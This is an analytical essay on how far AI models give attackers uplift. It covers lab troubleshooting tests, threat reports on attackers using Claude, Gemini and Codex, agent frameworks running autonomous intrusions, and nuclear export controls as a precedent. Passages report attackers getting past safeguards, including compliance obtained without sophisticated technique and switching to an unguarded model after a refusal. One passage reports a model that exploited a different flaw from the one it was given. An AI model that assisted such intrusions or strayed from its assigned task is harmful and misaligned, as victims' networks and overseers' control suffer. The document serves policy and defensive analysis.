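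The retry calculation can show how much the outcome depends on the attacker's part, even when the model's test score stays the same. Suppose a model names the right cause 60% of the time when it gets a good description. If the attacker both supplies a good description and carries out the remedy properly half the time, his chance on a retry is about 0.3, the figure for Model C, and he finishes 59.6% of the time with five attempts. If he does both only one time in five, he finishes 18.5% of the time, and if he does both nine times in ten, he finishes 91.7% of the time.

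A wrong diagnosis can also leave the user worse off than no diagnosis. If the forger's studio is damp and the model wrongly identifies the solvent as the cause, he may switch from a good solvent to a bad one and then have two faults to find.

Photographs can help a novice describe a problem. UK AISI took problems that novices meet when following a procedure, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading, and gave models a photograph with the sort of question a novice would type. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on the three tasks. The models' answers were far worse than advice from a PhD student in a relevant laboratory until mid-2025, when models outscored the experts for the first time. This test is closer to real use than the VCT is, because the wording doesn't give the diagnosis away. But the testers chose the photographs, whereas a novice has to think of taking one, which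 many people in the Cambridge trial never did. A photograph also can't show some causes, such as a bottle having been left out of the refrigerator overnight.

A model could bring out that kind of fact by asking follow-up questions, just as the restorer starts by asking the forger where he keeps the painting. The VCT can't measure this because the model has to choose among fixed statements as soon as it has read the scenario. A better test would give the model a vague account, such as "it didn't work and it looks odd", and have a person or program reveal each fact only when the model asks the right question. The difference between the model's score on this test and its score when given the complete description would show how much it depends on a well-informed user. Building the test would take little work, since existing questions already contain the facts.

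In longer sessions, a model that had followed the work from the start would know what the user did at each stage and might spot a departure from the plan before anything visibly failed. Pictures and questions can't help a user notice a problem if the user sees nothing worth asking about. UK AISI found that novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed, but this doesn't show that the extra conversation caused the success. People who get further have more to ask about, and more motivated people probably both talk to the model more and get further. Hong and colleagues saw no clear link between interaction and success when people were growing cells.

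The user's ability to judge an answer is the hardest part of troubleshooting for a model to improve. A beginner who can't assess a diagnosis can only try it, and in biology a trial may take days or weeks. A model could help by suggesting a quick check that distinguishes between two likely causes, as an experienced colleague would, but no published test seems to score models on this. UK AISI says that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the support that a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory.

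### Error messages

When a program fails, the computer usually prints the kind of error and the line where it happened. The user can copy this message exactly into a model without understanding it, and test the suggested fix within seconds. An intruder whose tool crashes on his own machine therefore needs much less skill to get good advice than a novice with a cloudy dish. He can also leave the whole process to an agent, which can run the program, read the message and try again on its own.

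OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. The model gets a short description of each flaw and the usual debugging tools, and it earns full credit if any of five attempts succeeds completely. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI thinks the model may have seen old flaws like these in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI lists this as a problem with the measurement, but it would have helped an attacker, because switching to another flaw when the first one fails is also troubleshooting.

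These advantages shrink once the intruder is inside someone else's network. A security product may stop his program without any message, or a command may appear to work but have no effect. Mamun and colleagues' agents often missed failures of this kind. An agent can't diagnose a failure it hasn't noticed, so at those steps the intruder is more like the novice in the laboratory.

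## Reports of attackers using models for parts of an operation

The uplift trials used volunteers and AISI's tests used simulated networks, but AI companies, security firms and government agencies also see some of what real attackers do with models, nearly all of it computer crime. Google DeepMind had already used more than 12,000 such cases in its search for bottlenecks. In 2026 several organisations published more detailed records, which show the steps that attackers hand to a model and sometimes how many steps in a row it carries out.

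### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models for cyberattacks. They chose these accounts from a larger number because they had enough detail about them, and matched the accounts' activity to the techniques in ATT&CK. Together the accounts had used Claude for all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, and the median account had used it for 16 techniques.

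Most of the account holders wanted help preparing an attack or hiding it.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

The last row is surprising because moving through the network was one of the hardest phases of AISI's 32-step attack, so help there should be valuable. Perhaps few of these people got that far. If only one in ten of the malware writers broke into a network, the 6.5% would be most of those who could use the help. Claude may also have been bad at this step, as Mamun and colleagues' agents often were, or Anthropic may have banned people before they reached it. The share of attackers who ask for help with a step is therefore a poor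 guide to whether the step is a bottleneck.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues add the three parts together because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. Adding is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but it differs from the product model, in which one missing step reduces the chance of success to zero. They accordingly warn that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

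It isn't clear why the scores rose. The most common techniques hardly changed over the year, and the median stayed at 16. Attackers' use of Claude to find user accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9%, while their use of it for phishing fell 8.6%. This shift towards later steps is small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed. Many accounts may also have been just below the cutoff for medium risk, so that a small increase in their scores moved them over it.

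Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company's summary of the study, adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company concludes that defenders can no longer judge an attacker's skill by how many techniques he uses. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the beginners had caught up. The numbers cover only what attackers used a model for, and a skilled attacker doesn't need to ask a model about things he does by hand.

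One group, a state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic stopped in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the software it had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which let the model carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next. This skill of joining the steps is the eleventh step in the ten-step example. ATT&CK had no entry for it, so an analyst who counted techniques would have missed what made the group dangerous.

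MSSP Alert's *Google*, a trade-press article, reports Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people involved in four to six critical decisions per attempted break-in. If staff time was the group's main limit, handing over that much work would let the same staff attack five to ten times as many targets. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

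### Prompt logs from attackers' own machines

Coding assistants log the user's prompts on the user's computer, and attackers sometimes make mistakes that let researchers find these logs. Biasini and five colleagues at Talos, Cisco's security research group, analysed a large collection of them in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026). The logs came from several companies' products, so they cover a wider range of models than Anthropic's records do.

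The Talos researchers found people using models to write malicious software, run criminal campaigns on a larger scale and look for flaws in software. Some of those looking for flaws wanted bug bounties, the rewards that software makers pay people for reporting flaws, so not everything in the logs is an attack.

Their main finding is that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what he gets out of a model. Beginners could write malicious programs that technically worked, but the programs did little and the beginners could hardly improve them. Skilled users got sophisticated tools. Kremer's function predicts this pattern, because help with one task is worth more to someone who does the other tasks well.

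Guru and colleagues appear to disagree. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of their risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. But they scored how worrying each person's use of Claude was, while Biasini and his colleagues looked at what people managed to build. A beginner can ask for something very worrying and end up with a program that barely runs.

The logs don't show that skilled users gained more. A good programmer who builds an impressive tool in a week with a model might have built it alone in three months, while a beginner who builds a feeble program may have been unable to write any program without the model. The beginner's uplift could be larger as a multiple, even though his program is much less dangerous.

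The Talos researchers also report that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique. One model objected to the operator of a denial-of-service business, but only after he had finished building his tools.

### Google's trackers in 2026

Google reports every few months on how attackers use AI, drawing on misuse of its own Gemini models and on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers saving time on separate tasks: researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, the group reported a move to "industrial-scale" use.

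The September tracker has examples of models fixing errors as well as writing code. One espionage group linked to China asked Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write attack scripts and phishing messages and to debug errors, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In another case, an attacker broke into a company's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' login credentials. The campaign took less than six hours. The agents looked for weak systems and dealt with their own failures, so nobody had to notice a problem and describe it to a model, the step novices in a laboratory struggle with most.

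ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* notes that operations of this speed and scale usually come from larger groups with more resources. But Google's researchers wrote in September that they had not yet seen attackers run fully autonomous operations against real targets, although models had been completing AISI's simulated network attack since the spring.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that several groups had begun using open-source frameworks that run teams of AI agents. Security testers use these frameworks to check their clients' defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine, ARTEX, the framework that has drawn the most attention, manages agents that plan and adapt as they scan a target, get in, move through the network and complete the objective. The FBI warned in November that attackers had used ARTEX since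 at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

Google described a framework called exploit_agent, found on a server that its owner had left exposed. The framework analyzed security updates to popular web applications to identify the flaws they fixed, then wrote attacks on those flaws and launched them against sites that might not have installed the updates. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human involved.

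Some press coverage described the finding more broadly than Google did. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, says that AI ran the attack with no human at any stage of the intrusion, but the Google statements he quotes cover only finding and exploiting the flaws. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished what it had observed from attacks that are autonomous at every stage. Google's own blog post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, encouraged the broader reading, although it describes only finding the flaw and building an attack.

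The narrower wording fits the evidence better. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages, such as exploring a network after a break-in. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google doesn't establish that an attack written by the framework led to the stolen data, or say how many organisations the operator attacked. A person may have run the later scripts. A note in one of the server's files calls the project a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing the framework.

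NDTV also describes a campaign with better numbers, which the security firm GreyNoise reported in September. An attacker used hundreds of AI agents against servers that manage office printing, and went from an empty workspace to the first victim in just under four hours. The agents broke into at least 440 servers at 395 organisations. They took login credentials from 280 victims, and secrets that protect a whole computer or network from 147. If each victim is one organisation, the attacker got credentials from about 71% of the organisations and the more valuable secrets from 37%. These are rare real-world figures for later steps of an attack, but they don't show how hard the break-in was, because they leave out the servers the agents failed to enter.

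Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to appear within three to six months of its November tracker, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which means between February and May 2027. The forecast is plausible because models can already carry out a whole attack in simulations, and in under three months Google's researchers went from seeing no autonomous operations to seeing one that covered two stages. But attackers may have less reason to hurry than the forecast implies, since someone who can break into hundreds of organisations with a little supervision gains only slightly more by removing it.

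Google also found that the current frameworks are easy to detect, because they generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code. That would be a serious fault for a spy who wants to stay in one company's network for a year, but a criminal attacking 2,000 companies can still succeed even if most of them notice.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's assessment

Eight days after Google's November tracker, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an account of the same frameworks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC wrote that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". It said the frameworks work faster than people,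 search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and are cheap to run on a large scale.

The weaknesses were often more basic than the recently fixed flaws that exploit_agent looked for. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default or leaked passwords, configuration mistakes and poorly protected connections between programs. The NCSC thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

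John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly still going after known problems, but with much greater speed and scale. In June, the security firm ReliaQuest likewise found that AI made attacks cheaper and faster without fundamentally changing how intrusions work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*.

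The NCSC's sentence is about the "typical threat actor". Someone who already knows how to test for weak passwords and move through a network gains no new abilities, but someone who has never broken into anything may gain all of the typical attacker's abilities at once. The NCSC's view can therefore be true alongside Anthropic's view that less sophisticated people can now get an AI to do work that once took technical knowledge.

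Attackers also seem to be exploiting more zero-day flaws, which the NCSC's description doesn't cover. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025, eleven a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. Finding an unknown flaw takes deep expertise, so if models are causing the increase, they are supplying a scarce skill. But the August figure covers only one month, and defenders with better tools may be catching more of these attacks. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who attributes the growing risk from newly found flaws to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". That suggests models are speeding up experts here more than replacing them.

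### If the bottleneck is labour

If the NCSC is right that most attackers could already do every step, the uplift in the product model would be close to zero, because the AI model would be no better than the attacker at any step. But a step can also be a bottleneck because it takes a long time, and an attacker who can do every step may still have too few hours to carry out operations often.

A hypothetical criminal works 2,000 hours a year, spends 20 hours on each target and succeeds with 5% of them. An agent framework then cuts his own time to one hour per target.

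| | Hours of his time per target | Targets a year | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| With the framework | 1 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| With a framework that defenders often notice | 1 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

His chance of success against any one target never improves, and in the last row it falls by more than half, but he still succeeds eight times as often. Researchers who gave skilled people one network to attack, with or without the framework, could conclude that the framework made them worse.

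The gain shrinks if each success brings more work that he has to do himself, such as negotiating a ransom and moving the money. If this work takes 40 hours per success, he can manage about 91 targets a year by hand or 667 with the framework. His successes rise from 4.5 to 33 a year, about a 7-fold gain instead of 20-fold.

An attacker may also run out of victims, as the ransomware gangs described by the Golden Gate Institute did. But if an attack takes one hour instead of 20, much poorer companies can become worth his time.

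Extra labour can also raise the chance of success against a single target. Suppose a company has 200 internet-facing systems, one of which still has its default password. An attacker with time to check ten systems has a 5% chance of finding it, while a framework that checks all 200 will find it almost every time. Neither approach requires unusual skill. The NCSC similarly says that a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. An analyst who estimates the chance of a break-in without considering how many hours the attacker has may therefore mistake a shortage of labour for a shortage of skill.

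If labour was the bottleneck, known groups should carry out more of their usual kinds of attack, including against smaller organisations. If skill was the bottleneck, people with no record should start doing things that only experts used to do. Most of what the NCSC and Google describe fits the labour explanation. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC's annual review found 88% of incidents at large organisations began in four familiar ways, including phishing and misuse of valid accounts. This supports the labour explanation less strongly than it appears to, because the four also include attacks on internet-facing applications, which would cover attacks on previously unknown flaws.

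Computing can also be a bottleneck. Google researchers wrote in September that the cost of powerful hardware and access to the best models was one of the main barriers for attackers who wanted to use AI. Help Net Security reports that criminals now sell stolen access to models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 100 million tokens AISI allows for one run on its simulated network would cost $10 to $2,500.

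### Limits of threat reports

An AI company can monitor only the people who use its own models. Each of the three companies would have seen only part of the work of the espionage group that switched between Claude, Gemini and Codex, and a company that saw only requests to debug errors could easily have mistaken them for ordinary programming. No provider can see what an attacker does with an open model on his own machine. The exploit_agent framework used both company-hosted and local models. Someone using stolen access would appear in the provider's records under the victim's account.

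Investigators like Mandiant can follow an attack regardless of which model the intruder used, but the evidence left behind may not show which steps a model did. The firm Infrawatch found the frameworks running on 8,105 machines on the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but legitimate security testers use the same software, so the count may include their machines.

The attackers in these reports are also not a random sample of all attackers. If 500 people asked a model for malware and another 500 asked for help inside a network, a provider that detected 60% of the malware requests and 20% of the others would ban 300 people for malware and 100 for the rest. Three-quarters of the attackers in its report would then be people who wanted malware. Anthropic's 67.3% could partly reflect how easy malware requests are to recognise.

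Guru and colleagues needed detailed cases, which adds another bias. Someone who asked for a single phishing email is unlikely to have left enough activity to map, so the median attacker probably uses a model for fewer than 16 techniques. The Talos logs are biased towards careless people, because careful ones delete their logs or keep their machines out of researchers' reach.

Most of these organisations also have products to sell. NDTV notes that Google's announcement promotes Google's defensive products alongside the findings. The NCSC has no products to promote, and its account matches Google's on most of the facts, so the commercial interest probably affects the headlines more than the evidence.

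None of these reports shows what the attacker could have done without the model, which is their most serious gap for measuring uplift. Anthropic knows that 560 people used Claude for malware, but not how many of them could have written it themselves, bought it, or used a free model instead. The Talos logs come closest to showing this, because a person's questions often reveal what he doesn't know. In one case in the logs, a model with safeguards refused an attacker's request, so he switched to a model without them, which did the task. The first model therefore offered him no uplift on that task over what was already available, though a provider that counted only its refusals would have recorded a success.

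Researchers could learn more by following the same attackers over time. Mandiant and government agencies have tracked some groups for years, and could compare each group's number of victims and hours per intrusion before and after it started using an AI framework. They would also need to compare these groups with ones that didn't adopt a framework, since attacks may be rising for other reasons. The comparison would still be imperfect because early adopters are probably more capable. But it could distinguish an increase in the number of attacks from an increase in their difficulty, which a count of banned accounts can't do.

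## Nuclear export controls as a precedent for protecting bottleneck steps

If would-be attackers lack a step, others can try to keep it out of their reach. Governments have done this with nuclear weapons since the 1970s without trying to keep all nuclear knowledge secret. Acton notes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) even requires "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear materials, equipment and knowledge between states. The strictest controls apply to a few materials and the equipment for making them.

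### Why governments guard fissile material

Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. *Policy and Technical Issues Facing a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (Mian and von Hippel, 2015) describes making enough of it as the largest obstacle to nuclear weapons since the first ones were built. States get it by enriching uranium or by reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Enrichment also produces the fuel for most nuclear power reactors, so governments can't simply ban it.

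If a state can retry failed steps, a government hinders it more by obstructing a bottleneck than by obstructing an easy step. Without retries, the choice wouldn't matter in the product model, because halving the state's chance at any necessary step halves its chance of finishing. With five attempts at each step, halving its chance at an easy step from 0.9 to 0.45 per attempt lowers its chance of getting through that step from nearly 100% to 95%. Halving its chance at a bottleneck from 0.05 to 0.025 per attempt lowers its chance of getting through from 23% to 12%.

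A step must also be practical to guard. By Acton's count in 2016, about 110 states could make some of the ordinary components used in nuclear facilities, but only 15 operated enrichment or reprocessing plants. Assembling a weapon would be much harder to monitor. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that assembly can happen in small laboratories, whereas making fissile material usually requires large facilities or gives off detectable emissions. Inspectors therefore treat fissile material both as a constraint on a weapons programme and as a warning sign.

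The best way to keep someone from getting bomb material depends on who they are. Acton writes that most experts think terrorists couldn't make fissile material, though they disagree about whether terrorists could build a bomb from stolen material. Governments guard against terrorists mainly by locking up existing material, but to guard against states they also have to control the equipment for making more.

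### The trigger list and the dual-use list

The NPT made its members require inspections when they exported equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material, but it didn't define the phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, 15 supplier states met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. The Zangger Committee's *History* sets out the three conditions they attached to exports to states without nuclear weapons:

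- The buyer must not use the material or equipment for nuclear explosives.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must be able to inspect how the buyer uses it.
- The buyer may pass it on only to states that accept inspections too.

The committee's list became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the inspections.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Seven major suppliers began meeting in London the following year, and they wanted to include France, an important exporter that had not joined the NPT. Their group, now the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), published its own export control list in 1978. The list was based partly on the Zangger Committee's but set stricter conditions for enrichment and reprocessing.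 The NSG now has 48 member governments.

The list had a serious gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had a secret weapons programme. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, much of the programme's effort had gone into buying goods that weren't on the list and using them to build equipment that was on it. In 1992 the group added a second list, of "dual-use" goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* gives machine tools and lasers as examples.

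The forger could exploit a similar gap. If a law stopped dealers from selling him blank old canvases, he could buy a worthless old painting and paint over it. To stop him, the law would also have to cover cheap old paintings, which many people buy to hang on their walls.

Banning dual-use goods would hurt ordinary industry, so governments check the buyer instead. Reitmann writes that they consider, among other things, whether the goods suit the declared use, whether the buyer has taken part in secret procurement, and whether the buyer's country could stop someone diverting the goods. A "catch-all" rule also lets governments block the export of an unlisted item if they suspect it is meant for a weapons programme. The burden on trade appears small. In 2022, export controls of all kinds covered 2% of the European Union's exports, and governments blocked 0.04%.

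Each government decides for itself, so a buyer refused by one can ask another. If 48 governments each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a purchase, a buyer who asked them all would have a 91% chance of finding one that agreed. The NSG's members therefore tell each other about refusals, and a government that receives the same request consults the one that refused it, which makes asking many governments more like asking one. Reitmann warns that members share less information than they used to, because relations between several of them have worsened.

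### Whether the controls worked

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than nuclear technology, and Acton finds it hard to argue that inspections played no important part in that. Inspectors gathered enough evidence to establish that Iran, North Korea and Syria had broken their agreements, even though all three cooperated poorly. The IAEA's board first found North Korea in violation in 1994, which gave other governments twelve years of warning before the country's first nuclear test, but they failed to use it.

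Acton compares inspections to burglar alarms rather than door locks because they can't physically stop a state, only deter one that fears being caught. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, partly because the rules assumed that nobody could hide the production of fissile material. Iran's enrichment programme began with foreign blueprints and components in 1987 and stayed secret until people outside government exposed it in 2002.

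Export controls may also slow a state down. Acton estimates that a meaningful enrichment capability costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even for a state that uses stolen designs. But few states have tried to build weapons, and each had its own reasons to hurry or wait, so the number of years the controls added is hard to estimate.

The strongest criticism comes from Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who once advised the US State Department. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argued that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s machine for enriching uranium, without foreign help or controlled goods. His evidence included the history of centrifuge programmes in about 20 countries and once-secret government studies. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had also interviewed the technical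 directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He said technology had once been a barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes him as saying that the technology needed for weapons had not changed while states' own abilities had grown steadily.

If Kemp is right, the small number of nuclear states is weak evidence of how well export controls work. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a weapon. Kemp attributes this restraint mainly to good relations with the rest of the world and norms against nuclear weapons. He wants governments to concentrate on why states want the bomb.

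The states that worried other governments most provide some evidence against him. Acton writes that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all used centrifuges based on designs stolen from a European company. A stolen design would not be worth much if centrifuges were easy to develop. But a state that could develop centrifuges alone might still buy a design to save a few years. The purchases therefore show that the designs gave some uplift, but not that the buyers would have failed without them.

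### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working for a company in the Netherlands when India tested a nuclear device. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how he copied centrifuge blueprints, took them back to Pakistan, and used them and his European contacts to build the plant that made the fuel for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints on the black market. Iran and Libya bought them. Iraq declined because it feared a sting operation, and instead got help from several disaffected German engineers.

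Khan's network shows how quickly controls on a bottleneck step can fail. The controls relied on a few suppliers agreeing not to sell, but one customer of stolen information became a new supplier outside that agreement. Ransomware gangs rely on the same kind of trade when they buy access to a company's network from another criminal.

Buying the parts and designs for a missing step didn't always give the buyer a bomb. Libya had Khan's parts and blueprints, but Kemp thinks its political and bureaucratic institutions held it back, and Britain and the United States later persuaded it to give up the programme. Kemp says that running a large research project is still hard, and that this was "possibly" the problem in Iraq too. In the product model, the purchase raised Libya's chance of success at one step but left its chance low at another, which export controls don't cover.

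A bottleneck can move in two ways. A step may stop being hard for anyone, as Kemp believes the centrifuge did, or one attacker may get past it and stall at the next. In both cases, a control on the old step still looks sensible because the step is still necessary, but Kemp argues that it no longer stops many people.

### How AI might move the nuclear bottleneck

Allison and Herzog think AI may make tacit knowledge less of a barrier to nuclear design and manufacture by guiding less experienced staff. They expect models to gain this ability as a by-product, because companies train general models in mathematics, programming and science for commercial reasons. They also think AI may help with producing fissile material, especially when combined with new manufacturing methods. They acknowledge that models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's.

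They also report a more optimistic argument, by the political scientist Montgomery, that states will struggle to fit new technologies into their weapons programmes, as they have before. They reply that AI is different because people everywhere already use it at work, so a state will have staff who know how to use it. That seems right about the software but is less convincing about the weapons work, since the researchers who interviewed former weapons scientists found that people learned much of it by working alongside each other for years.

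To explore what might happen, Allison and Herzog built a model of a race between technology that helps a secret programme and technology that helps detect one. Each side has a score, P for the proliferators and D for the detectors, and the gap between them is

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where RAI stands for Relative Advantage Index. P starts at 20 in 2025 and climbs an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. D starts at 50 and rises in two steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. States start secret programmes at an assumed rate of one every 20 years. The chance of detection depends on RAI and never falls below 10%.

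The table gives the chance of at least one undetected breakout (a secret attempt to build a weapon) within ten years, for three growth rates of P and two other scenarios. In the "moonshot" scenario, governments invest early and D reaches 82. In the other, states start up to four times as many programmes once they see that detectors have fallen far behind.

| Early doubling time of P | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, states respond to the gap | Moonshot, states respond to the gap |
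|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog offer these figures to compare policies, not as predictions. They conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI grows slowly or moderately. If it grows very fast, they would turn to controls on the technology itself, such as limits on releasing model weights, or to reducing states' reasons for wanting weapons. Kemp also argued for reducing those reasons in 2014, without mentioning AI.

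The results depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D. Detection is nearly certain when D is ten points ahead and drops to near its 10% floor when P is ten points ahead. Once the proliferators are clearly ahead, each further year adds about 0.045 expected undetected attempts, because 0.05 attempts start each year and 90% of them escape detection. P overtakes D after about 6.3, 4.4 and 1.1 years at the three growth rates, and multiplying the remaining years by 0.045 gives roughly the published results in the first column.

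The ceiling on P, which represents the physical limits that remain even with perfect design advice, therefore matters a great deal. Allison and Herzog set it at about twice the level that ordinary detection reaches. A ceiling of 40 would keep the detectors ahead throughout and the chance of an undetected breakout below 1% at any of the three growth rates. Someone who thinks fissile material will stay hard to make however good the advice gets would choose a low ceiling, while someone who agrees with Kemp would doubt that it is hard even now and might start P much higher than 20.

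A single score also can't show which step AI has made easier. P would rise if models became good at explaining weapons design or if they made enrichment easier to hide. Explanations of weapons design give little to a state that has no fissile material, while hiding enrichment affects the step that inspectors rely on. A version with a separate score for each step would be harder to build, but it would show whether AI had made the bottleneck step easier.

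### Physical goods and copies

In *Concluding Observations*, Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, cyber as the hardest, and biology in between. Her ranking is a good guide to how far the nuclear precedent applies to AI misuse.

Nuclear inspectors can check for missing uranium by comparing what a factory received with what it holds and has shipped, because the amount of uranium stays the same except inside a reactor. A shortfall suggests that someone took some, although measurement errors and sampling mean that inspectors can never be certain. The same check can't detect copied model weights or saved answers, because the company still has its weights and saving an answer removes nothing.

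Khan's blueprints are the closest nuclear equivalent to copied weights. Once he had copied them, no government could take the information back. But a buyer still needed parts, a factory, staff and a few hundred million dollars, and export controls could obstruct some of those purchases. Even with a model's help, a biological project still needs materials and laboratory work. A network intrusion may need nothing beyond the model's help, because the program the model writes is the finished tool.

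### Few suppliers and many

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven countries. When Acton wrote, companies in only seven countries sold power reactors internationally, so a handful of governments could set the terms. The few companies that make the strongest AI models could agree on similar terms, but their lead doesn't last as long as the reactor suppliers' lead. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish UK AISI's 32-step network attack, and Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can now download, finished it the same year.

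A control that lasts only months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix the flaws that a new model finds. But it has to start before a company publishes the model's weights, because the company can't recall them afterward.

The leading AI companies could also copy the NSG's notices of refusal. One espionage group divided its requests between Claude, Gemini and Codex, so each company saw only some of them. If the first company to ban the group had told the others, they could have looked for it too. Companies would have to protect customers' privacy when sharing this information. The NSG has had a similar problem, as its members have never agreed to share their refusals with the IAEA, partly because some worry about commercially sensitive information.

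Notices don't help with suppliers outside the group. In the logs that Cisco's researchers studied, one model refused an attacker, who then switched to a model with no safeguards and got what he wanted.

### Known buyers and anonymous users

An export licensing officer knows the buyer, the goods and the declared use, and can take time to check them. An AI company may know little more than an account name and a payment method, and it has to answer within seconds. The user can also claim any purpose. If the forger says he is writing a novel set in 1925, his request for letters in period French looks reasonable.

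OpenAI has something closer to an end-use check for biology. GPT-Rosalind-6, the version of GPT-6 Astra that it offers to approved laboratories, refuses fewer troubleshooting questions. The company relaxes its controls for customers it has vetted, much as export controls allow dual-use goods to go to vetted buyers. This lets it guard a step that ordinary biologists also need without denying them help with it.

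A buyer can pass vetting and still intend harm. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme. In response, the NSG's members committed in 1994 to approve an export only when satisfied that it wouldn't contribute to the spread of weapons, whatever treaties the buyer had signed. A vetted laboratory could likewise employ someone who intends harm, so monitoring of its staff's questions should continue after the laboratory is approved.

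### Lists that fall behind

The Zangger Committee has revised its definitions eight times since the 1970s. The NSG's experts draft entries for new technology and also discuss dropping items that have become too common to control, in effect recognising that a step is no longer a bottleneck. But the largest changes followed failures. The NSG formed after India's nuclear test and added its dual-use list only after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme.

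Inspections also use a list, which covers the exports that states must report to the IAEA. The agency's board can amend this list without asking every member state, but by 2016, nearly two decades after adopting it, the board had not considered the proposals to update it.

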